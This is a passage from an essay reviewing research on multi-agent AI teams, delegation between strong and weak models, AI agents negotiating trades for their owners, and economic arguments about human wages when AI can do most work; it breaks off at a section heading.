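The evidence for a threshold at exactly 45% is weak. Those two benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so the typical margin of error for a single score was about 20 percentage points. The 0.040 in the formula is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and so is the 0.236 after correcting for the tendency of results from the same benchmark to resemble each other (*p* = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the result that survives this correction is that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. This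 doesn't show that adding agents stops helping.

The equation explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add little predictive power. The equation identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the main study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

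In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the threshold on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another model playing the customer. In their team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team's token limit was five to six times what a single agent typically wrote.

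The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and company and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, and a team should have helped, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

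Yang and Shi acknowledge that some of this was a design fault. The orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, so the database agent followed only about a quarter of its orders to change records exactly. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. Their result therefore doesn't refute the threshold for well-designed teams, but it shows that specifying work for another agent can be difficult when the agent giving orders doesn't know what the other can do.

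### Work lost in discussions and handoffs

Teams can also lose correct work that a member has already done. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common testing system, BenchAgent, and compared six published team designs with a single agent. All ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and attempted each of 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks three times.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
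|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent, by 3 points, and it used 27% more tokens. It gradually improves its agents' prompts, and prompt improvement also seemed to produce most of the gain in Qi and colleagues' market. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and was less accurate. Three of the teams used fewer tokens than the single agent, but they were also the least accurate.

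Fu and colleagues looked at 371 school mathematics problems where they could compare the first ChatEval agent's answer with the team's final one. The discussion made 36 correct answers wrong and corrected only 6 wrong ones. In one case, other agents had stated the correct answer, but it didn't reach the final output.

The results don't fit the 45% threshold well. The single agent scored above 45% on all ten benchmarks, yet ChatEval raised the score for following detailed instructions from 63.1% to 85.3%. However, Kim and colleagues intended their rule for tasks that require interaction with an environment, and most of these problems require little.

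GAIA, a test of research with tools, is closer to what they had in mind. With GPT-4.1, the single agent scored 37.6%, and three of the six teams did better, led by Jarvis at 46.7%. With a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.9% and every team did worse. According to the threshold, teams should have helped in both cases. Fu and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

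The software around the agents may matter more than how many there are. Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which created agents as it needed them. This team scored 66.7% on GAIA with about 53,000 tokens per task, while BenchAgent's single agent scored 37.6% with about 460,000. The two systems had different limits and ways of running tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison which feature made the difference.

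In all these tests, one agent could have done the whole job. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, studied work that no agent was allowed to do alone. Their benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only its own department's systems and some shared tools such as email, and must ask colleagues for anything else. The 300 tasks include handling IT incidents, updating staff records and approving purchases.

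The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62.0% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.7%. Individual agents were much more reliable. On single-stage tasks, DeepSeek's agents did their own part correctly about 88% of the time. Compounding explains part of this gap, since four agents that are each 88% reliable would all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.88⁴).

But handoffs also caused failures. The agent that maintains the company's knowledge base succeeded 64.4% of the time when it started the task itself, but only 34.4% of the time when the human resources agent started it. Yu and colleagues found that agents earlier in the workflow often forgot to pass on a request or left out essential information, such as the text of an article. In three-stage workflows, 77.3% of attempts were correct after the first stage, 61.4% after the second and 24.5% after the third.

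DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used about 4 million input tokens per multi-stage workflow, compared with 0.7 million per single-stage one. Yu and colleagues' main results don't include a single agent with access to every system, so they can't show how much overhead the division into departments adds. A company might accept that overhead anyway to keep staff records away from the agent that answers customers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that teams are easiest to justify when their members really differ in permissions, models or owners.

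### Strong and weak models in one team

Most of these teams consist of copies of one model, but Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. The centralized mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model.

| Orchestrator | Workers | Score | Difference from all-strong team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 19% | −15 points |
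| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | 21% | −13 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | −19 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | −14 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37% | −6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | −1 point |

In each pair, the team did better with the strong model as the worker than as the orchestrator. A strong orchestrator apparently couldn't make up for poor research by its workers. The Claude results are uncertain, because Kim and colleagues report a score of 32% for the all-strong team elsewhere in the paper, which would turn both losses into gains. Mixed teams that debated scored an average of 2 points higher than all-strong ones.

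A year later, *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) had much more success with a strong model in charge. Its system splits up each request rather than routing it whole. The frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, leads every task and hands over only the legwork, such as finding the relevant code, running tests and searching documents. The helper is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that runs on a single chip.

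Sol solved 29 of 50 long programming tasks alone and 29 with the helper. With the helper, its cost per task fell from $2.11 to $0.70, or to $0.81 including a market price for the helper's work. On BrowseComp-Plus, where Kim and colleagues' mixed teams had done badly, Sol answered 193 of 200 questions alone and 192 with the helper, while its own cost fell by 37%.

The helper solved only 5 of 30 programming tasks alone, and an even smaller model with 2 billion parameters solved none. Yet the smaller model was almost as useful to Sol, which solved 30 of the 50 tasks with its help, and Sol's own cost was about the same.

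To keep checking easy, Gu and Lin told Sol to write the code itself and to ask for reports of at most 150 words, with file names, line numbers and exact error messages. Sol could then verify a fact by looking at one place in the code instead of repeating the search. For document searches, a program looked up each quotation in its source. Without these instructions, Sol solved only 22 tasks when working with the smallest model.

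Much of the saving came from the instructions alone. Sol normally delegates to copies of itself, and the instructions cut its cost to 60% of the original even with those copies. Replacing them with the weaker Qwen model brought the cost down to 33%.

Delegation saved less on short tasks. When Sol would have needed fewer than 25 calls to finish a task alone, delegating cut the cost to about 60% of what Sol would have spent alone, and on 11% of these tasks it raised the cost. When Sol would have needed more than 200 calls, delegating cut the cost to about a quarter and never raised it. Writing instructions and reading a report take some effort however small the job is, so a small job may not be worth delegating. Delegation also increased the median time for a programming task from 25 minutes to 38.

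### Delegation as models improve

When a model gets faster, delegation becomes more attractive only if the overhead of delegating also falls. Suppose the frontier model trades one proof for 20 reviews and spends 0.0025 hours checking each review. Each review then takes 0.0075 hours of its time, 0.005 for a share of the proof and 0.0025 for checking, compared with 0.01 hours to do the review itself. Now suppose the frontier model becomes twice as fast at both proofs and reviews, but checking takes as long as before. Each traded review now takes 0.0025 hours for the proof and 0.0025 for checking, the same 0.005 hours the model would need to do the review itself. Its opportunity costs haven't changed, but the gain from trade has disappeared. If checking had also become twice as fast, the trade would still save a quarter of the time.

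There is some evidence that better models are better at delegating. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that only models above a certain level of performance can run a team effectively. This could explain why some of Fu and colleagues' teams helped GPT-4.1 on GAIA while none helped Qwen3-32B. Developers can also train the skill directly. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), training made a model benefit more from delegating research, while the tokens it used per question rose by only 2%.

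A model can also be better at its own work without being better at handing work over. In Yu and colleagues' multi-stage workflows, a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters completed more individual stages than one with 35 billion (56.7% versus 52.5%) but fewer whole workflows (15.0% versus 22.5%). The larger model often tried to do another agent's job without the necessary tools. The gap in completed workflows is only three out of 40, so it may not hold up in a larger test.

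Gu and Lin's comparison of two frontier models suggests that efficient models have less to delegate. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts, and alone it solved 34 of the 50 programming tasks in an average of 18 turns, compared with Sol's 29 tasks in 84 turns. Helpers cut Sol's cost to 34% of its solo cost, but Opus's only to 69%. Opus also wrote longer instructions, about 130 words instead of 45, and used its helpers mainly to learn about the code before changing it. With helpers it solved an average of 38 tasks, slightly more than alone, so a strong model may still benefit from helpers when the saving is small.

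These are different models from different companies, and how they work may matter more than how capable they are. Yang and Shi tried to measure directly whether the benefit of a team declines as models improve, but their results were compatible with a steep decline, no change or an increase. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare successive versions of the same model, measuring the costs of working alone and of delegating for each version.

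## Who gets the gains when a strong agent bargains with a weak one

If a trade is worth the effort of communicating and checking, the two owners still have to agree on an exchange rate. In the example of proofs and reviews, comparative advantage only limits that rate to between 10 and 50 reviews per proof. The rate they settle on depends on what each could do without a deal and how well each bargains.

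### What bargaining theory predicts

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that researchers still use as a benchmark. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of AI agents that haggle over a price, describes it as the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If *r* is the number of reviews per proof, the owners in the example should choose the *r* that maximizes

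(*r* − 10) × (50 − *r*)

The answer is 30, which gives each owner 20 of the 40 reviews gained per proof.

A better outside option shifts the rate in its holder's favor. If another customer offered the frontier model's owner 30 reviews per proof, the owner would refuse any lower rate, the range would shrink to 30–50, and the Nash solution would rise to 40. Without that customer, the small model's owner could get a better rate if its model became twice as fast at proofs. It would then give up only 25 reviews to write a proof itself, and the Nash solution would fall to 17.5. The gain from trade would shrink from 40 reviews per proof to 15, but the small model's owner would give far fewer reviews for each proof.

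Patience matters too. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a series of alternating offers in which each side loses something by waiting. Let *δ*₁ be the fraction of a deal's value that the side making the first offer keeps if the deal comes one round later, and *δ*₂ the same fraction for the other side. The side that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁ × *δ*₂)

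If the gain keeps 90% of its value to both owners after each round of delay, and the frontier model's owner makes the first offer, that owner gets about 53% of the gain, at a rate of about 31 reviews per proof. If the gain keeps only 40% of its value to the small model's owner, the frontier model's owner gets about 94%, at a rate of 47.5 reviews per proof. When both owners are equally patient, the split approaches the Nash solution as rounds become very short. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) cites this result to support using the Nash solution as a target for AI negotiators.

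In both theories, being better at the work doesn't by itself improve a party's terms. If the frontier model doubled its speed at both proofs and reviews, the limits would still be 10 and 50, and the predicted rate would stay the same.

But both theories also assume that nobody bargains badly, and owners who send AI agents to negotiate can't count on that. A weak agent might concede too soon and agree to give 45 reviews per proof. The small model's owner would then get only 5 of the 40 reviews gained, but would still do better than if its own model wrote the proofs. If the agent agreed to 55, the owner would lose 5 reviews per proof. To tell a small share of a gain from a loss, researchers need to know what each side would have had without the deal.

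### An office market run by Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much the choice of agent matters when people trade real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and talked with Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

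Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the Opus-only markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after completing a survey.

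The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
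| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

These price differences are large for a market where the median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. Added together, they imply that an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

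The simple averages show a similar gap. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, and Haiku agents sold to Opus agents for $18.84, according to a blog post by dgallitelli that draws on Anthropic's technical appendix. These averages cover different items, so the table's estimates, which compare sales of the same item, are better evidence. Even those may be too high, because Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

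The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. But these averages may hide a gap if the ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, because an agent that got good prices in both roles would still average about 4.

Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That difference isn't significant (*p* = 0.345), but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a real preference. The result is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that people with weaker agents won't realize they are getting worse deals.

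Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, also found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

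The participants in Project Deal were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with their colleagues, using money the company gave them. Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. Businesses bargaining with strangers might push a weaker agent harder or check its deals more carefully.

### Larger gains and smaller shares

A stronger agent may find better deals and also claim more of each one. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen et al., ICML 2026) measured both effects in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided up items, negotiated treaties or decided which public projects to fund. The games varied in how capable the agents were, how many took part (up to ten) and how far their interests conflicted.

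More capable agents increased the total gain but extracted more from weaker agents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative as capability rose within the range of current frontier models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose a better agent on one side raises the total gain from 30 to 40. If the weaker side's share falls from 50% to 40%, it gets 16 instead of 15 and still benefits from its opponent's improvement. If its share falls to 30%, it gets only 12.

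A Princeton thesis from April 2026 with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, describes how to measure exploitation in such games. In two of its three games, it compares what the stronger agent gets with what that agent would get under the Nash solution. An agent can get far more than this benchmark and still leave its partner better off than with no deal, so a high exploitation score doesn't show that the weaker side lost by trading. The thesis also reports strong signs of exploitation in its diplomatic game, whereas the conference paper reports that treaty bargaining was more stable than the other games when agents had unequal abilities. It is therefore unclear which kinds of negotiation best protect weaker agents.

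Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measure the gains in dollars. In their experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and if they fail, both get nothing. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three tiers each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

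When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the lowest tier achieved 91.0% of the largest possible joint profit, the middle tier 96.4% and the top tier 98.9%. Better models therefore wasted less of the potential gain, but these figures don't measure what happens when a strong model bargains with a weak one. The top tier took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the lowest. In the main experiment, each round of delay reduced the value of a deal. After Liang and Xu subtracted this loss, the top and lowest tiers both achieved only about 65% of the possible profit.

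They also paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5 mini. The table shows average profits before the cost of delay, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 |

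When only the buyer switched from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.2, joint profit rose by $72, but the seller's profit fell by $97. When only the seller switched, joint profit rose by $61, but the buyer's profit fell by $93. The side with the weaker model still earned at least $562 on average, compared with nothing if the two had failed to agree. The increases in joint profit are less certain than the changes in the split, because mixed pairs overall were not significantly more efficient than matched ones.

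These results give each side a reason to use the stronger model, whichever model the other side uses. Against an opponent using GPT-5.2, a seller earned $247 more with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5 mini, and a buyer earned $45 more. But when both sides used GPT-5.2, the buyer earned $48 less than when both used GPT-5 mini. A buyer might therefore pay for the stronger model only to reduce the loss caused by the seller's use of it.

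### Capability, style and patience

GPT-5.2 got better terms partly by holding out. When it sold to GPT-5 mini, they took an average of 2.46 rounds to reach a deal, compared with 2.03 when GPT-5 mini was the seller. But general capability doesn't always bring this kind of bargaining skill.

Bargaining style strongly affected how the top models from different companies split the profit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the joint profit when buying from its rivals and 48% when selling to them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, although it was about as efficient as GPT-5.2 when each bargained with itself. Gemini opened by demanding 82% to 92% of the profit. When selling, Qwen tended to respond to offers by adding a margin to its costs, which left most of the profit to the buyer.

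The patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each side affected the split more than the model's tier did. The experiment's main settings explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation and tier for 8%. The split also depended on which company had made the model.

The agents also didn't exploit differences in patience as fully as theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, a perfectly rational buyer would have received about 13% of the profit, but the AI buyers got 40%. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. This tendency towards an even split protects the weaker side, as long as the stronger side shares it.

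Patience made a difference in Liang and Xu's study, where the instructions told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. In Project Deal, employees' instructions to bargain aggressively made little difference, perhaps because they mainly changed an agent's manner. An agent's owner may therefore gain more by giving it a good reason to wait than by telling it to be tough.

An agent can also understand the other side well without bargaining well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and warranty. Some agents received a ranked summary of the other side's preferences. They understood the summary and mentioned it early in their reasoning, but did not reliably use it to get a better deal. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller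 did worse than when neither side had it.

Sellers often accommodated the buyer without getting enough back, although an informed agent could have given way on terms that mattered little to it and asked for something valuable in return. The final agreements also followed the first proposed price much more closely than what the agents valued. When Cosentino and colleagues required agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer, the agreements were no more efficient.

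*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) argues that improving models' general abilities isn't enough to make their negotiations rational or fair. Zhang and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results. Another version of their abstract, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, adds that greater capability did not steadily improve results when agents' interests conflicted strongly. Still, in comparisons of models from one company, such as those by Anthropic and by Liang and Xu, the stronger model usually gets better terms.

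### When the weaker side actually loses

Liang and Xu could detect losses because they knew the seller's costs, the buyer's expected revenue and what both sides would get without a deal. They told agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. But one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of the agreements between models in the lowest tier, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. In one negotiation, a buyer proposed paying $2,400 for 40 units it could expect to resell for about $2,161. The buyer stated in its reasoning that the offer left a small profit.

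Each model was bargaining with a copy of itself, so a stronger opponent didn't cause these losses. The agents miscalculated or failed to check the result. Nearly all the loss-making contracts came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which don't reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason at length, made such contracts only 2.9% of the time. If more cheap models start to reason at length, these losses should become rarer. Until then, Liang and Xu recommend that a separate program check the profit on every contract a weak model negotiates.

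An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), had nine models negotiate consumer purchases of electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost. To compare unequal pairs, the study matched a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, against weaker ones, GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models.

Compared with a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less, so the weak side got a smaller share of the gain. Zhu and colleagues present the sellers' figures as lower profits but calculated them from the price paid, so the effect on profit would be larger. If the price fell by 14%, a seller with costs of 80 that could have sold for 100 would earn a profit of 6 instead of 20.

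The study also counted how often agents broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below the wholesale cost in 7.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. A sale below cost is a loss for the seller, but GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs, so some of these sales may not have been below cost. Going over budget is weaker evidence of a loss because the product might still be worth its price to the buyer.

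Some buyers even paid more than the retail price, which is a loss if they could have bought the same product in a shop. This typically happened when a buyer with a large budget revealed it early and the seller raised its price to match. DeepSeek's models and the three strongest OpenAI models in the study never paid above retail. Agents with large budgets also bargained less hard and tended to accept the first price within their budget. They won price reductions up to 9 percentage points smaller than agents with tight budgets did. Owners might therefore get better prices by giving their agents a limit below the most they would pay, at the risk of missing some deals.

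People who bargain for themselves may be at a similar disadvantage. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, now an old model, matched or outperformed trained business-school students in exercises from a negotiation course.

Project Deal provides less evidence about losses. Anthropic had asked sellers for their minimum prices, so it could check for sales below them, but its main results compare prices between models. In the real market, one buyer's agent bought a snowboard he probably didn't need, identical to one he already owned. Every agent in that market ran on Opus, so a strong negotiator can still make a bad trade if it doesn't know enough about its owner. Anthropic similarly concluded that the book market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the participants, rather than because they traded badly.

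### Bargaining over goods that don't exist yet

All these experiments test exchange rather than specialization. In the office market, people gained because a buyer valued an item more than its owner did. Liang and Xu's sellers produced goods to order, but they couldn't choose to make something else. The gains in Ricardo's example arise from deciding what to produce in the expectation of trading it later, and none of these agents had to make that decision.

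Specialization can weaken a party's position before it bargains. Suppose the small model's owner spends all 10 hours on reviews before agreeing on a rate. The owner now has 500 reviews, no proofs and no time to write any. While its model could still write proofs, the owner would have refused to give more than 50 reviews for one, but that outside option is gone. If the small model's owner values a proof at 80 reviews, it would still accept if the frontier model's owner demanded 70.

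At that rate, the small model's owner would have 150 reviews left after buying 5 proofs. If it had never specialized, it would have had 5 proofs and 250 reviews, so it loses 100 reviews by specializing. Economists call this a hold-up problem. An experiment that starts after the goods are produced would still record a gain for both sides, because the owner prefers 5 proofs and 150 reviews to 500 reviews and no proofs.

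The frontier model's owner is less exposed because it still produces both goods. An owner that expects such treatment may refuse to specialize, and then neither side gains. To avoid this, the small model's owner could insist on an enforceable rate before its model starts work, or reserve enough of the model's time to write its own proofs.

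## Human workers when compute is scarce

A company can switch its hardware from a small model to a frontier model, but it can't convert a person's working hours into computing time. In this respect, people fit the theory of comparative advantage better than weak AI models do. Several economics writers argue that people could therefore keep their jobs, perhaps at good wages, even if AI became better at every task.

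The comparative advantage argument is stronger on jobs than on wages. Wages depend on how much compute an AI needs to do a person's work, what that compute costs, and whether AI also uses the land and energy that people need to live.

### The case for well-paid work

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). At any given time, the world has a limited amount of compute, and human brains and muscles don't use any of it. Smith calls compute a producer-specific constraint because it limits AI but not people.

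In Smith's example, one unit of compute can run an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI electrical engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000 and the doctor has to find other work, which would be worth less than $200. The doctor should therefore keep the job, although the AI is five times as good at it. Smith adds that people in a society made rich by AI might pay $2,000 for the human doctor's appointment.

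The economist Josh Hendrickson restates the argument in terms of prices. In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), *w* is the hourly wage, *c* is the price of a unit of compute, and *L* and *A* are what an hour of labour and a unit of compute produce at task *j*. A person should do the task if

*w* / *L*(*j*) < *c* / *A*(*j*)

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and processes 4 insurance claims an hour, which works out to $5 per claim. If a unit of compute costs $30 and processes 10 claims, the AI is cheaper, at $3 per claim. But if the wage fell to $10, the worker would cost $2.50 per claim and get the job back.

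Hendrickson expects something like this across the whole economy. As AI improves, employers want more compute and less labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are the cheaper choice for some tasks. He also expects economic growth to create new tasks, and cheaper labour to encourage firms to find more work for people. But in this account people keep their jobs partly because they become cheaper to employ, and Hendrickson recognizes that having a job would be little comfort if wages fell to subsistence level.

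The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) that human work will keep its value. His follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (2025), explains that AI is a perfect substitute for people only if it replaces the same number of them at every task. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute. More AIs of this kind make people more productive, because a person who takes over some economics frees AIs to write software.

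Higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. Tabarrok therefore relies mainly on other forces. He expects new technology and equipment to make workers more productive, as they have in the past. He also expects people to own the AIs and spend some of the profits on services from other people. He calls his argument plausible rather than a mathematical deduction. It could fail if robots caught up with people at physical work without adding much to technological progress, or if people spent most of their income on status goods that only AI could make.

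None of this guarantees a living wage. Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's article on subsistence wages, guessed in January 2025 that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

### Quality, overhead and the supply of compute

Days after Smith's essay appeared, the software engineer Steve Newman replied with *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024). He objected that AI would work better as well as faster. A patient won't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate, and a company won't let a person drive its van if AI drives more safely. One of his readers answered that the best AIs would be too expensive for such jobs, because they would be busy working on fusion power or cures for diseases.

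Smith's example can show when each of them is right. Here *λ* again stands for what the compute is worth in its best other use. An AI appointment produces $1,000 and uses compute worth *λ*, for a net gain of 1,000 − *λ*. A human appointment produces $200 and costs the wage *w*, for a net gain of 200 − *w*. The human doctor is the better choice only if

*w* < *λ* − 800

When *λ* is $2,000, the doctor can charge the full $200 the appointment is worth. When *λ* is $900, the doctor has to charge less than $100 to be the better choice. Once *λ* falls below $800, the AI is better even if the doctor works for free.

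The result would be different if five human appointments could replace one AI appointment. The doctor could then charge up to *λ*/5, which is $180 when *λ* is $900 and still $20 when it is $100. Workers can make up for being slow by accepting lower pay, but they can't always make up for poor quality that way, because a patient who needs one good operation can't use five bad ones instead.

Newman also expected that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain the job to a person. Such transaction costs lower the wage an employer can afford to pay. If they exceed the price of having an AI do the work, hiring a person is not worthwhile at any positive wage.

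Newman's most important objection concerns the supply of compute. In emails he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he accepted that compute is always limited in the short term, but asked why a planner who cared only about material wealth would spend resources on keeping people alive when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith replied that comparative advantage does need a constraint specific to AI, and that whether one would last depends on the technology.

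By the end they agreed that people would have plenty of work if something limited how efficiently resources could be turned into more AI. Governments could create such a limit by restricting the energy that data centres use. The limit could also be natural, though Newman doubted that a serious natural limit would arise. They also agreed that sharing out wealth, for example from natural resources, would make jobs less necessary. Without such a limit or shared wealth, many people could become very poor if AI replaced human skills in every area.

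Smith also responds to people who think compute will become too cheap to matter. He argues that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so its opportunity cost keeps growing. This is a good reason to think that compute will always have some other use. But the doctor's wage depends on the value of the last unit of compute, which can fall while the total value of AI rises. Once the most valuable engineering projects have all the compute they need, the next unit goes to something less valuable.

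### Why wages have a ceiling

Suppose an AI needs *α* units of compute to do what a person does in an hour, and each unit costs *p*. The AI then costs *α* × *p* per hour of human work. If the wage is higher than this, an employer can save money by switching to AI. As employers switch, demand for labour falls and demand for compute rises, which pushes wages down and the price of compute up until

*w* ≤ *α* × *p*

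If a person costs *h* more per hour than an AI to instruct and check, the wage limit is *α* × *p* − *h*. Wages can stay above it for a while if employers are slow to switch, or for longer if the law requires a person or customers insist on one. They can fall below it if many people compete for the same work.

Scarcity can keep *p* high, as Smith hopes. But if companies can build and run more compute for less than *p*, they have a reason to do so until the price falls to their cost. Wages therefore stay high only if compute remains expensive to produce or its production is restricted.

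A worker who can do several jobs should choose the one for which an AI would need the most compute. Suppose a unit of compute costs $0.20, and an AI needs 2 units to do an hour of bookkeeping but 50 to do an hour of plumbing. Replacing a bookkeeper for an hour then costs $0.40, and replacing a plumber costs $10. Someone who can do both jobs should choose plumbing, which can pay up to $10 an hour.

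If the price of compute then falls to $0.02 a unit, and better software cuts the compute needed for plumbing to 5 units an hour, replacing the plumber costs $0.10 an hour. The most the plumber can earn in a working year of 2,000 hours falls from $20,000 to $200.

Whether the plumber becomes poorer depends on what happens to prices. Suppose a year's necessities originally cost $10,000, half for goods and services that AI can produce and half for the land and energy that go into housing, food and heating. The original wage of $20,000 buys twice what the plumber needs. In every case in the table, the price of the AI-produced half falls by 99%, as the wage does.

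| Price of land and energy | Cost of a year's necessities | Share that a $200 wage can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 99% | $100 | 200% |
| Falls by 90% | $550 | 36% |
| Stays the same | $5,050 | 4% |
| Doubles | $10,050 | 2% |

If all prices fall as much as the plumber's wage, the plumber is as well off as before. If land and energy prices stay the same, the plumber can buy only 4% of what a person needs, even though everything else is almost free. To survive on wages alone, the plumber needs land and energy prices to fall by at least 97%.

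In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because they would have income from other sources, such as investments. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument depends on people having investments or a claim on someone else's.

### Restrepo's model

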